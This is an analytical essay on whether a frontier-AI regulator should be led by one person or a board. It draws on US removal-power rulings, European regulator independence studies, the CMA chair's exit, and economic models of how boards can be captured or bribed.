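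The *Slaughter* majority also did not decide whether Congress can protect judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, and it did not address inferior officers or career civil servants. The article *A President Unbound* argues that the ruling has in effect overturned the 1988 decision on the independent counsel and a 1958 decision that protected members of a commission that only judged war claims. Agencies that mostly decide cases already look vulnerable. In December 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the president could dismiss members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling the day after *Slaughter*, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports.

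A US regulator that set binding standards for frontier AI, fined developers and sued them would have all the powers that the Court called executive, and no founding-era institution resembles it. The president could almost certainly remove its leaders at will, whether it had a single head or a board. A body that only tested models and published the results couldn't stop a release, but it might have a better claim to protection from removal. The majority in *Slaughter* contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress.

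### What a commission keeps when its members can be dismissed

Sotomayor warned that a commission's other safeguards would lose their force without removal protection, and gave the FTC as her example. In January 2025 it had three Democrats and two Republicans. On his first day, Trump made one of the Republicans chair. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as outgoing chairs customarily do, which left two members from each party. Trump's nominee for the empty seat was already before the Senate, so he was probably only weeks from a majority when he dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Slaughter and Bedoya, in March. He didn't need their seats to control the FTC's decisions, but dismissing them removed every commissioner who might object to those decisions.

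The nominee joined in April, and another Republican left later in the year. When the Court ruled in June 2026, the FTC had two commissioners and three empty seats.

Staggered terms had therefore delayed the president's control by a few months at most. A new president usually has allies on the commission already, because of the party limit, and the outgoing chair's resignation opens another seat. A president who instead had to wait for three of five evenly staggered seven-year terms to end would need between 2.8 and 4.2 years. Once members serve at will, the president doesn't have to wait at all.

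Senate confirmation is a more durable obstacle. A president can now remove a commissioner alone but needs the Senate's approval to install a replacement, because federal law doesn't allow temporary "acting" members on independent commissions. It does allow an acting head at most single-head agencies, and presidents have used this to put trusted officials in charge of the CFPB without a Senate vote on the post. However, a commission's seats may stay empty, and enough dismissals can leave it without a quorum.

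**Party-balance rules** seem to have been more effective than many scholars expected. The usual doubt was that a Democratic president could obey the letter of the rule by choosing liberal Republicans, and a Republican president by choosing conservative Democrats. *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) was the first article in at least half a century to examine this systematically across agencies. It used political donations to estimate the ideology of appointees to a range of commissions from the Carter to the Obama administrations. In recent decades, appointees from outside the president's party have tended to resemble others in their own party rather than the president who chose them.

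Feinstein and Hemel suggest that the parties changed. When Congress wrote many of these rules, both parties had liberal and conservative wings, so a president could find a sympathetic member of the other party. Polarisation has left few such people, which has made commissions with a party limit more ideologically mixed. *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)* gives an example from 2017, when Trump nominated Kevin McIntyre, a lawyer who had donated to Republicans, to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission together with Richard Glick, who worked for Senate Democrats and had often donated to their party.

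That is good evidence about whom presidents appoint, but it does not measure how much those members change decisions, and it comes from a period when presidents rarely tried to dismiss them. The rule also does not require any Democrats on the FTC, so a commission of two Republicans and three empty seats complies with it. Trump left the dismissed Democrats' seats empty, whereas Bednar had feared that a president might fill such seats with milder members of the same party. At-will dismissal may also weaken the bargaining that produces paired nominations, because senators gain little by confirming a president's candidate in exchange for one of their own if the president can then fire theirs.

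**Recorded dissent and public votes** inform outsiders even when they do not change the result. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires federal agencies led by a group to hold many of their meetings in public, but it doesn't apply to agencies led by a single director. A commissioner who has seen the full file and loses a vote can also publish their reasons, whereas an official who disagrees with a single director usually has to keep quiet, leak or resign.

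The FTC's ban on noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival employer, shows how dissents by a board's minority can matter. The FTC voted three to two to adopt the ban in April 2024. Both Republican commissioners published dissents arguing that Congress had never given the agency the power to write such a rule, and four months later a federal judge in Texas struck down the ban largely for that reason. The judge might have reached the same view without the dissents, but they gave the ban's opponents an argument from inside the agency. In September 2025 the FTC, by then under Republican control, voted three to one to stop defending the ban. Slaughter, a Democrat whom a court order had put back in office for a few days, dissented. The Supreme Court soon suspended that order, which left the FTC with no Democratic commissioners.

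**Voting rules** could give more protection, because they need not depend on a particular member's courage or job security. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still set a quorum or require more than a bare majority. Suppose a five-seat AI commission could have at most three members from one party and needed four votes to issue a rule. The president's three allies would then have to persuade at least one other member. The law would have to require four votes rather than four-fifths of the members in office, because the president could otherwise dismiss the other two members and leave the three allies able to issue rules alone.

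Even the stricter version would only prevent the agency from acting. This would stop a president from using it against a disfavoured company, but one who wanted no AI regulation could still get that by firing two people. The Federal Election Commission has had a rule of this kind for decades. It has six seats, of which each party can hold no more than three, and its main decisions need four votes. Neither party can use it against the other, but it frequently deadlocks.

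### Were commissions independent before *Slaughter*?

The ruling would matter less if commissions had never been very independent. Devins and Lewis (2023) reached roughly this conclusion in *The Independent Agency Myth*, using two large surveys of federal officials, one in 2014 under Obama and one in 2020 under Trump. In total, 554 political appointees and 4,776 senior career officials took part. The two presidents governed very differently, so a pattern that appears in both surveys is unlikely to reflect one president's habits.

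In these surveys, independent agencies were no more expert than ordinary executive agencies, and they had less influence. They also did not seem especially well insulated from politicians, and their policies did not seem especially stable. Devins and Lewis attribute this partly to the president's power to name the chair and fill seats as they open, after which policy shifts towards the president's party. Presidents and senators can also disable a commission by leaving seats empty. Senate Republicans did this to the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, by refusing to confirm Obama's nominees.

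The size of the government is another problem. Devins and Lewis counted 123 federal agencies in 1935, 30 of them independent, and 423 in 2021, 47 of them independent. Presidents and Congress have too little time for the smaller ones, which struggle to get their vacancies filled and to coordinate with the rest of the government. Devins and Lewis recommend that Congress stop using the independent design for new programmes and move small independent agencies into the executive branch. They would leave the large ones alone, since moving them might do unexpected harm.

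The surveys are large, but they record officials' opinions of agencies, and an official at the SEC may judge expertise more strictly than one at a small grant programme. They also don't separate the effects of staggered terms, party balance and removal protection, so they can't show how a commission without removal protection compares with a single head who also lacks it. The results are broadly compatible with the Bush-era ratings of commissions' regulatory programmes.

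Devins and Lewis were right that presidents already controlled most of what large commissions did, and the FTC's expected Republican majority in 2025 fits their account. Their conclusion that the legal fight had fairly low stakes, and that Republicans would not restore presidential power by winning it, has held up less well. Before 2025, a president had to tolerate an opposition minority that could read the files, question staff and publish objections.

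Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter*, expects larger effects. He noted in his concurrence that Congress has given independent agencies wide powers to make rules and judge cases, and that the president now controls those powers at all of them at once. A company that had fallen out of favour might survive one agency's investigation and then face a new rule from a second and a prosecution that began with a third. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) attacks the ruling and calls it ironic that the starkest account of its dangers came from a justice who supported it.

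### The CFPB and the SEC under four administrations

The CFPB and the SEC both regulate financial firms and have been through the same changes of president since 2011. Comparing them gives some idea of what a commission adds, although the two agencies differ in much more than their leadership.

Congress insulated the CFPB's director about as well as it could. Besides the fixed term and removal protection, it let the bureau get its funding from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress. At first this worked. Richard Cordray, an Obama appointee, stayed for the first ten months of Trump's first term, and in October 2017 he issued a rule, without needing any Republican's agreement, that required payday lenders to check whether borrowers could afford to repay.

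Cordray resigned that November, and policy changed almost at once. Mick Mulvaney became acting head while remaining White House budget director. In January 2018 he announced that the bureau would reconsider the payday rule, and he requested no new money for the next quarter. The bureau announced roughly 55 enforcement actions in 2015 but only 11 in 2018. Trump's next choice, Kathy Kraninger, repealed the core of the payday rule in 2020 but also brought 48 enforcement actions that year. She and Mulvaney served the same president, so the change between them suggests that a single-head agency's activity depends heavily on who leads it.

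*Seila Law* then made the director removable at will. On the day Biden took office in January 2021, he asked Kraninger to resign, and she did, almost three years before her term would have ended. Under Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, the bureau turned to bank and credit card fees, and in 2024 it tried to cap most credit card late fees at $8. Trump dismissed Chopra in February 2025. The new acting head, Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director, told staff to stop nearly all their work and tried to cut their number from about 1,700 to around 200. That July, Congress lowered the bureau's maximum funding by almost half.

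Lawsuits slowed the cuts, and in December 2025 a full federal appeals court agreed to reconsider whether they could go ahead. As of late 2026, the bureau still has a single director with no removal protection, and *Slaughter* did not change its legal position.

The SEC's policy also changed with each president, even though a commission runs the agency. Its chairs left when a new president took office, and the new president's party soon had a majority on the commission. In March 2024 the SEC voted three to two to require companies to disclose climate risks. A year later, under Republican control, it voted to stop defending the rule in court.

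The SEC's enforcement work was steadier than the CFPB's, however. Leaving aside routine follow-up cases and late filings, the SEC brought 507 enforcement actions in its 2015 financial year and 490 in 2018, while the CFPB's count fell by about 80%. No one at the top of the SEC tried to dismiss most of its staff in 2025. Having several commissioners with their own offices and public votes may make it harder to shut an agency down quickly.

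Politics probably explains more of the difference. Many Republicans had opposed the CFPB since its creation and wanted it much weaker or gone, whereas the financial industry depends on a working SEC to keep investors' trust. If Congress had given the CFPB a five-member board in 2010, a president determined to close the agency could have appointed three members who shared that goal. Closing it would have taken longer, and any Democrats still on the board could have described what was happening.

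The SEC also shows that written protections were a poor guide to who would be dismissed. Its last Democrat, Caroline Crenshaw, had no written protection but stayed until January 2026, well after her term expired. The FTC's Democrats had explicit protection, but Trump dismissed them in March 2025. His choices about each agency seem to have mattered more than the wording of the law. Crenshaw's departure left the SEC with only Republican members, the same result as at the FTC but without a dismissal.

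The CFPB's record before *Seila Law* suggests that boards are not inherently more independent than single directors. While removal protection lasted, a single director could resist a new president for longer than a commission's majority could, because there was only one seat and it might not fall vacant for years. But when the director was replaced, control of the whole agency changed. A commission usually changed direction sooner but kept a minority that could monitor the new majority. Without removal protection, a single-head agency loses its only means of resisting the president, and a commission may lose its minority.

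### Two readings of *Slaughter*

The ruling arguably removes the main reason to create a commission, though Sotomayor's dissent supports this reading more strongly than the majority opinion does. She quoted a 1941 history of the regulatory commissions, according to which everyone in Congress who proposed a trade commission wanted it to be independent. If independence was the purpose and is no longer available, Congress is left with the drawbacks of a board, including slower decisions and blurred responsibility. A president who can fire all five members can direct all five, so having a single director would at least make it clearer to the public whom to blame. Devins and Lewis advised against using commissions for new programmes even when commissioners were still protected from removal.

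The other reading is that a commission's remaining features matter more now that removal protection is gone. A president who controls every regulator can combine their powers, as Gorsuch warned, so anything that forces a pause or a public explanation becomes more valuable. The president needs the Senate to confirm three people to install a loyal majority on an empty five-seat commission, whereas an acting director needs no confirmation for that post. Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more between administrations after the ruling. A board, unlike a single director, can be required to get votes from both parties, which would dampen those swings.

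The first reading fits what happened at the FTC better. Its staggered terms, party limit and tradition of dissent all depended on opposition members staying in office, and a president who could dismiss them made all three ineffective within a few months. A new commission with the same statute would be just as vulnerable. The second reading is right that voting rules and Senate confirmation still limit a president who fires commissioners, though they mainly constrain one who wants the agency to act.

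For AI, the choice therefore depends partly on which of two dangers seems worse. A president might use the regulator to punish one developer and favour another, and a commission that needed votes from both parties would make this considerably harder. But a president might also want the regulator to do nothing while developers release dangerous models. No way of allocating seats would prevent that, and a rule requiring more votes to act would make it easier. Congress would have to limit inaction by other means, such as deadlines that courts can enforce or duties that bind developers without a decision from the agency.

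## Does a board protect a regulator from ministers elsewhere?

The US Supreme Court's rulings on dismissal apply only in the United States, and many legislatures elsewhere still protect the leaders of regulators from removal. But in a parliamentary system the government usually controls a majority of the legislature, so ministers who cannot dismiss a regulator's leaders can often abolish the agency or merge it with another. They can also decline to renew a leader's term or ask a leader to resign. A board might make this harder because ministers would have more people to replace.

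### Scoring independence on paper

Most comparisons across countries rely on an index of formal independence by the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi. *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002) applied it to 33 regulators in seven European countries, and *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005) extended it to 106 regulators in 17 countries. About a fifth of those 106 regulators scored zero because a ministry did the regulating itself, and the highest score was 0.83 out of 1.

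The score averages five equally weighted parts: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board members, its relationship with government and parliament, its control over money and staff, and its regulatory powers. The first two parts contain the same six questions: how long the term is, who appoints the person, when they can be dismissed, whether they may hold another government office, whether their term is renewable, and whether the law requires them to be independent.

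Protecting the head from dismissal adds little to the total score in this scheme. The dismissal question scores 0 if a minister can dismiss the head at will and 0.67 if the law allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy. Because this is one of six questions in one of five parts, the protection adds 0.67 ÷ 30, or about 0.02, to the total. Funding the agency with industry fees instead of government money adds 0.05, more than twice as much. Gilardi acknowledged that any way of combining the parts is "unavoidably arbitrary" and chose equal weights for simplicity.

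The index has no question about how many people hold the agency's powers, and a single-head regulator can score well on it. Oftel, then Britain's telecoms regulator, had a single director general and scored 0.74 in Gilardi's first study. The Financial Services Authority, which had a board, scored 0.56.

A high formal score also doesn't necessarily mean that a regulator is independent in practice. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) compared the formal scores of 16 European regulators with a measure of their actual independence from politicians, based on factors such as partisan appointments and ministers' influence over budgets. The formal scores explained about 5% of the variation in actual independence, and the link was not statistically significant. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms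 regulator was less independent in practice.

A larger study, *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012), found a modest link between regulators' formal and actual independence. It used the dates in office of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in Western Europe, and treated a regulator as less independent in practice if its chief executives changed often or tended to change within six months of a new government. The raw correlation was only 0.03, but a clear relationship appeared after adjusting for how well each country respects the rule of law and how many parties must agree before its government can act. Even then, a typical difference in the rule of law between countries, roughly that between Spain and the UK, mattered about twice as much as a typical difference in formal independence.

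Hanretty and Koop tracked only chief executives, so their measure would miss a government that kept the chief executive and replaced the rest of the board. In one of their examples, the new Greek government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator after the March 2004 election. But outright dismissals were rare. Most chief executives "tend to jump before they are pushed", and the largest group of political departures consisted of chief executives whom the government did not reappoint.

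### Do more independent authorities do better work?

The same two researchers later tested whether formal independence improves a regulator's work. *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (Koop and Hanretty, 2018) covers competition authorities in 30 wealthy countries from 2005 to 2014. They scored each authority's statute for independence on 18 items, which they weighted with a statistical model rather than by hand. Another 11 items measured accountability to politicians, such as duties to submit plans, budgets and reports. They measured quality with the one-to-five star ratings that the *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication, gives authorities each year.

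More independent authorities had better ratings, after adjustment for staff numbers, legal powers, the general effectiveness of each country's government and a few other factors. An authority that was average in every respect had a 20% chance of earning four stars or more. If its independence rose to the level of the top fifth, that chance rose to just over 40%. More accountable authorities had worse ratings. A similar increase in accountability cut the chance to about 12%, although this effect was not significant in every version of the analysis. Koop and Hanretty suspected that routine reporting duties create paperwork, or let politics back in because officials anticipate what politicians want. They still thought accountability was worth having for democratic reasons.

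The ratings are a reasonable measure of reputation, but they may favour independent authorities. They combine the editors' own judgement with a survey, mostly of competition lawyers and economists, to which only about one in seven of the experts approached replied. The editors also give credit for pursuing politically sensitive cases, including cases against former state monopolies, so an authority may earn stars partly for resisting ministers. *Does Independence Affect Regulatory Performance?*, a study of competition authorities in the EU, avoids this problem by counting cases, and found that more independent authorities investigate more and issue more decisions. But a high caseload can mean that an authority has failed to deter wrongdoing.

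None of Koop and Hanretty's 18 items records the number of leaders, yet their scores seem to be mixed up with it. Five of the items concern board members, and many of the authorities near the bottom have one person at the top:

| Competition authority | Leadership | Independence score | Stars, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Commission | 2.17 | 3 |
| Italy | Commission | 1.66 | 3.5 |
| United States (FTC) | Commission | 1.52 | 5 |
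| United Kingdom | Governing board | −0.39 | 4 |
| Canada | Single commissioner | −1.43 | 3.5 |
| Germany | Single president, with separate panels for cases | −1.44 | 5 |
| Poland | Single president | −3.52 | 3 |

*Scores and stars from Koop and Hanretty.*

The benefit the study attributes to independence could therefore come partly from having a board, and any benefit of a board could come partly from independence. The analysis cannot separate the two effects, and comparing individual countries helps little. Germany's authority had the same top rating as the FTC despite a far lower score, and Mexico's commission had the highest score in the study but a rating of only three stars.

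### What telecoms regulators report

A survey of telecoms regulators shows in more detail how ministers exert influence. EU law requires these regulators to be independent, sets a minimum term of three years for their leaders, and allows early dismissal only if leaders no longer meet conditions set in national law before their appointment. Batura and Kozak (2022) examined how this independence works in practice in *Study on the NRA independence*, written for BEREC, the body that brings Europe's telecoms regulators together. Thirty-four regulators in 33 countries responded.

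Eighteen of the regulators had both a board and a head, 12 had only a head and four had only a board. When asked who makes decisions, 19 named their head and 15 named a board, and some gave more than one answer. At least one regulator leaves some decisions to chambers of senior experts, which its head cannot overrule.

Most of the regulators said they felt little or no outside influence on their daily decisions. But fourteen have to follow government instructions or guidance on at least some matters, and only eight never need to consult ministers or get their approval. Regulators most often need approval for their budgets, which affect a board and a single head alike. Several reported that governments delayed approving money or new staff without good reason.

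Over the previous ten years, seven regulators in Batura and Kozak's survey had a leader dismissed early, and 19 did not. One of the seven had six early dismissals, though Batura and Kozak judged most of them justified. They did not compare dismissals at single-head and board-run regulators, so the survey cannot show which form protects leaders better. The regulators also reported on themselves, and their own association commissioned the study.

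The survey does suggest two ways boards can differ from single heads. Parliaments take part in appointing board members more often than in appointing heads, so a minister may have less control over who joins. Members are also appointed in rotation on 12 of the boards, but on six they are all appointed at the same time and can be replaced as abruptly as a single head.

The question about dismissals left out departures that followed a reorganisation. But in interviews, some regulators said governments had used mergers and restructuring to end the appointments of heads and board members.

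### How a reorganisation can remove a regulator

Protection against removal attaches to an office, so if a new law abolishes the office, its holder loses the job without anyone having to prove misconduct. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled twice on removing regulators this way, in one case about a single head and in another about board members.

Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri as data protection supervisor in September 2008 for six years. He held the office alone. A new constitution replaced his office with a data protection authority from the start of 2012, ending his term almost three years early. The new authority also had a single head, a president whom the government gave a nine-year term. EU law at the time required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence", and the European Commission sued Hungary.

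In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court ruled that this independence includes the right to serve a full term. If a government could end a term whenever it liked, the supervisor might comply with its wishes in advance to keep the job. The Court agreed with Hungary that it was free to redesign its institutions, but held that a change of model did not justify removing Jóri, because transitional rules could have let him finish his term.

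In 2013 Spain merged its telecoms, energy, competition and several other regulators into the National Markets and Competition Commission. The telecoms regulator's president, Bernardo Lorenzo, and one of its board members, Xabier Ormaetxea, lost their posts before their terms ended. They challenged this in Spain's Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU telecoms law.

In *Ormaetxea Garai* (2016), the Court held that a country may merge its telecoms regulator into a larger one, provided that the new body is still competent, impartial and independent. But the merger alone was not a lawful reason to dismiss the president and a board member early, unless the country had rules ensuring that such dismissals did not endanger the regulator's independence. The risk of immediate dismissal could make people doubt a regulator's neutrality, even if the government had good reasons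 for the reform.

Formal independence scores can miss this danger. Koop and Hanretty gave Spain's old competition commission a score of 0.89 and the merged commission 1.56, so by their measure the competition regulator became more independent. The same reform unlawfully removed two telecoms regulators from office.

Neither judgment depends on the number of leaders, and the Spanish case shows that a board does little to protect its members from a merger, which can remove them all on the same day even if their terms are staggered. The choice between a single head and a board matters more when a court later rules for the person who lost the post. The *Hungary* judgment came more than two years after Jóri had left, when less than six months of his original term remained, and his successor stayed in office. In Spain, the Supreme Court annulled the two dismissals, and Lorenzo and Ormaetxea joined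 the merged commission's board in 2017.

A board can make room for a member who returns after being dismissed, but a single head can return only if the successor leaves. At one of the telecoms regulators that Batura and Kozak surveyed, the head won an unfair dismissal case in court, and the replacement then lost the job early too. A court may hesitate to order a successor's removal, especially if the successor has done nothing wrong. Even on a board, though, two returning members may not restore the old majority, and by then years of decisions will have gone the government's way.

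These rulings rest on EU laws for particular sectors, so a regulator of frontier AI would not automatically benefit from them. A legislature could write the same protection into the agency's statute by requiring any successor body to keep the existing leaders until their terms end. A later legislature could repeal the clause, but it would have to do so openly.

### The chair of the UK's competition authority

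The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a governing board, while separate panels decide its in-depth merger and market cases. Marcus Bokkerink became its chair in September 2022 for a five-year term. The statute that created the CMA lets a minister dismiss board members only on grounds such as incapacity or misbehaviour, not for disagreement over policy.

Keir Starmer's government, which took office in July 2024, wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. Some companies and investors had complained that the CMA was too slow and too ready to block mergers. In January 2025 ministers called in the heads of several regulators to discuss their ideas for growth. Days later, on 21 January, the government announced that Bokkerink was stepping down as chair and that Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, would replace him on an interim basis.

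The government did not accuse Bokkerink of misconduct or use its power to dismiss him. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, said he had recognised it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's mission and strategic direction. The press widely reported that ministers had forced him out. Supporters of the change argued that an elected government may set a regulator's priorities, and that nobody had interfered in any particular case. Critics thought other regulators would learn from the change to avoid displeasing ministers. They also objected to the choice of Gurr, because the CMA had gained new powers over the largest technology companies only three weeks earlier.

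The distinction between priorities and cases is common. Kovacic (2011), in *Competition agencies, independence, and the political process*, argues that politicians may properly say whether merger control is too strict or too lenient, but should not be able to stop an authority from blocking a specific merger. By that standard, ministers were entitled to ask the CMA to change its approach. But getting the chair to leave goes further than giving an opinion, and it may affect cases indirectly if the remaining members fear for their own posts.

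The CMA's policy moved in the direction ministers wanted. In February 2025 the government asked it, in a draft "strategic steer", to put growth and investment first. The CMA promised to cut the discussions that precede a formal merger review from 65 working days to 40, and to clear simple mergers in 25 working days instead of 35. It also became more willing to approve a merger in return for promises about the companies' future conduct, where it had previously preferred them to sell part of the business.

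It is hard to say how much of this followed from replacing the chair. The chief executive, Sarah Cardell, had announced a review of the policy on such promises in November 2024, and in December the CMA let the mobile networks Vodafone and Three merge on conditions that included investment commitments. The government had been pressing for change since the autumn, so the CMA may already have been responding before Bokkerink left. The CMA also continued its work on technology companies, and in October 2025 it formally placed Google and Apple under its new digital powers.

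An earlier case allows a rough comparison with a single head. Until 2003 one official, the Director General of Fair Trading, held many of the UK's competition powers. In 2000 the government chose not to reappoint the director general, Bridgeman. According to press reports that Hanretty and Koop cite, some observers thought he was not up to the job, while others believed that he had refused to open inquiries for political reasons. He still finished his term, whereas Bokkerink left a board with removal protection more than two years early.

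Two cases are too few to show that single heads are safer, and Bokkerink's departure changed the leadership less than a director general's would have. Cardell and the other board members stayed, and the panels kept their power over the largest cases. But ministers showed what they wanted from the board without replacing a majority of its members. Batura and Kozak recommend that a dismissal involve several bodies, such as an independent committee, and not only the minister who appointed the leader. That would help a leader who refuses to go, but it would not have applied to Bokkerink, because he resigned.

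## Which form is harder for industry to capture?

A regulator that can resist pressure from ministers may still give way to the companies it supervises. The crudest method is bribery, which Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think is unusual in the United States. Companies more often rely on implicit deals, such as campaign donations to the politicians who oversee an agency or the prospect of a good job for officials who leave it. They may need no deal at all under what researchers call cultural capture, where officials have absorbed the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that what helps the industry helps everyone.

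Capture is also a matter of degree. Suppose a safety rule would bring benefits worth $100 million a year and cost $60 million. If lobbying weakens it so that the benefits fall by $30 million, the rule is still worth having, and Moss and Carpenter would call the capture weak. If the benefits fall by $50 million, the public would be better off with no rule, and the capture is strong. They suspect that strong capture is rare. They also observe that companies now more often try to weaken or block regulation than to use it against new competitors. A company trying to weaken or block regulation gains from anything that slows the regulator, so a slow board may suit the industry even if it is expensive to bribe.

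### Do more members cost more to influence?

A company seeking a favour has to win over three members of a five-member board, but only one person at an agency with a single director. Economists call spending on such favours rent-seeking, because it decides who gets the money without producing anything. Congleton (1984) modelled this spending in *Committees and rent-seeking effort* and found that it tends to be smaller when a committee awards the favour than when a single administrator does. He suggested that the lower spending might explain why committees are so common even though they take longer to decide.

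Later models suggested that the result depends on its assumptions. Congleton assumed that lobbying determines each vote with certainty. Amegashie (2002), in *Committees and Rent-Seeking Effort under Probabilistic Voting*, assumed instead that lobbying only makes a favourable vote more likely, and found that total spending could be higher or lower under a committee than under a single administrator, depending on how strongly the members and the administrator respond to lobbying. Lockard (2006), in *Note on rent-seeking and committees using a proportionate-sharing rule*, found that when a regulator can divide favours among applicants, a committee could attract less spending, the same amount or more, depending on the norms its members follow.

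Low spending doesn't prove that a committee resists influence, either. Companies may spend little because they have no hope of success, or because a small amount is enough.

### Why a majority can cost almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows how cheaply a board can be bribed. Suppose a developer wants a regulator to approve a dangerous AI model. A single director who opposes approval, and who would need $1 million to make up for the distress of seeing the model released, will approve it for slightly more than that. Now replace the director with five members who feel the same way and decide by majority. The developer privately promises each of them $1 for voting yes, plus another $1 million if that vote is decisive, meaning that exactly two of the other four vote yes. Each member is then better off voting yes whatever the others do, and if all five vote yes, no vote is decisive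 and the developer pays only $5 in total.

| How many of the other four vote yes | Result for a member who votes no | Result for a member who votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None or one, so the board refuses the model either way | $0 | Gains $1 |
| Two, so this member's vote decides | $0 | Loses $1 million, receives $1,000,001 |
| Three or four, so the board approves the model either way | Loses $1 million | Loses $1 million, receives $1 |

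Each member ends up $1 better off by voting yes, whatever the others do. All five therefore vote yes and the model passes, with no single vote being decisive. The developer keeps every promise and pays $5 in total for a decision that costs the members $5 million. Agreeing beforehand to vote no wouldn't help the members, because each would still gain by breaking the agreement.

Nobody is likely to send commissioners an offer in this form, but an industry could more plausibly have a reputation for finding excellent jobs for the commissioner whose vote rescued it. The same reasoning shows that boards have a weakness even without any payment. A single director knows they are responsible for a bad decision, whereas a board member can believe the outcome would have been the same regardless of their vote, and so may give in for a small reward.

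The trick fails if the developer can only offer a fixed sum for each yes vote. Dal Bó found that the developer then has to compensate a majority in full. Buying three of the five members' votes would cost $3 million, three times as much as buying the single director's.

### Secret votes, reputations and unanimity

Secret voting has the same effect, because a developer that sees only the board's decision can't tell whose vote was decisive. It can still promise members money if the board approves the model, but it has to offer three of them $1 million each. But secrecy also hides the votes from the public, which may remove a member's fear of being seen to vote for a dangerous model.

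Dal Bó added this fear to the model. Let θ be what a member loses when the bad decision passes, and r what a member's reputation suffers from a public vote for it. On a board with N members, where M votes make a majority, the developer has to pay whichever is smaller:

N × r, or M × (θ + r)

The first amount buys every member's vote, so that no vote is decisive and the developer only has to make up for the damage to reputations. The second buys a bare majority and compensates each of its members in full. Under secret voting the public blames the whole board for a bad decision, and the price is always M × (θ + r). A single director costs θ + r. With θ at $1 million, the prices for a five-member board are as follows:

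| Damage to reputation (r) | Single director | Board with public votes | Board with secret votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | Almost nothing | $3 million |
| $100,000 | $1.1 million | $0.5 million | $3.3 million |
| $250,000 | $1.25 million | $1.25 million | $3.75 million |
| $1 million | $2 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| $2 million | $3 million | $9 million | $9 million |

A board that votes in public is therefore cheaper to capture than a single director only if members care much more about the outcome than about their own reputations (more than four times as much in this example). Public votes also let outsiders identify the members who voted badly and replace only those. Dal Bó concluded that a committee should vote in secret unless public pressure on individual members is both strong and well informed.

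Pressure on an AI regulator may be better informed for some decisions than for others. Journalists and campaigners can judge whether a commissioner voted to weaken a rule on incident reporting, but few could tell whether a vote to release a model was a mistake, particularly if the test results are confidential. Keeping release votes secret would better protect them from pressure, but it would also prevent commissioners from publishing dissents, which many people regard as a main benefit of a board.

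Requiring unanimity defeats the scheme without secrecy, because every yes vote is then decisive. The company would have to compensate all five members in full, for a total of $5 million. *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) bases its theory on this idea. In its model, every expert already knows whether a project is good for society, so a second expert adds no information. Additional members are useful only because a company has to bribe them too.

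In the same model, the number of members needed depends on μv/S, where v is the company's gain from approval, S is the largest benefit or harm the project could bring to society, and μ is how much weight an average expert puts on a bribe compared with an equal benefit to society. If μv/S is 1 or less, one expert is enough, because bribing them wouldn't be profitable. If it is 9 and all experts are equally corruptible, the committee needs nine members. If it is 9 but corruptibility varies a lot from person to person (following an exponential distribution), three are enough, because under unanimity the most honest member decides. Approval of a frontier model could be worth billions of dollars to its developer, which would make v large and is a reason for a bigger committee.

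Name-Correa and Yildirim found two other ways to make bribery more expensive. A company that doesn't know who the experts are has to spread its bribes over people who may have no vote. Experts will also demand a larger bribe if they must write a laborious report to justify approval. Commissioners can hardly be anonymous, but the outside specialists who review a model for an agency could be, whether the agency is run by one person or five. Threats are a harder problem. A company prefers them to bribes because it doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, so the threat costs it nothing.

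A committee that must approve models unanimously refuses many safe ones. Unanimity also protects the public only when the industry wants the regulator to act. If a board needs all five votes to adopt a safety rule, a company can stop the rule by capturing one member. A four-vote requirement, which would help to keep a president from misusing a US commission, lets two captured members block a rule. A statute could address this by requiring more votes to approve a risky model than to restrict one.

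### Telecoms regulators in 33 countries

These models derive officials' behaviour from assumptions about what they want. Bergman and Fredén (2023), in *Collegiality and efficiency in bureaucracy*, instead compared real regulators where one person makes the decisions with those where a group does. They surveyed European telecoms regulators to find out who makes the decisions, and combined the answers with data on broadband in 33 countries. They measured success by penetration, the share of households with a broadband connection, and analysed mobile and fixed broadband separately. Their regressions adjusted for each country's type of judicial system and for socio-economic factors.

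Countries where a director general decides alone had higher mobile broadband penetration. For fixed broadband, Bergman and Fredén could not establish any effect of the decision-making structure.

Bergman and Fredén explain the difference by what the companies in each market want. Mobile operators are in similar positions, because each is expected to build its own network or share one on commercial terms. They compete for customers but largely agree on what they want from the regulator, so the information they give it tends to be biased in the same direction. Bergman and Fredén argue that a forceful individual is better placed to resist this pressure. In fixed broadband, the dominant company has to let rivals use its network at a regulated price. It wants a high price and its rivals want a low one, so each side has reason to expose the other's exaggerations. The regulator gets fuller information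 without having to search for it, and a board with varied views can weigh the arguments well enough.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The regression includes several controls but covers only 33 countries, so a few unusual ones could produce the result. Finding an effect in one market but not the other also doesn't establish that the markets differ, because the fixed-broadband estimate may be too imprecise to reveal a similar effect.

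Countries also did not adopt these structures at random. The Nordic countries took up mobile technology early, and several of them run their telecoms agencies under a director general for reasons unrelated to broadband. Adjusting for the judicial system may remove some of this confounding, but probably not all of it. Regulators are also hard to sort into two groups, because many European telecoms regulators have both a head and a board.

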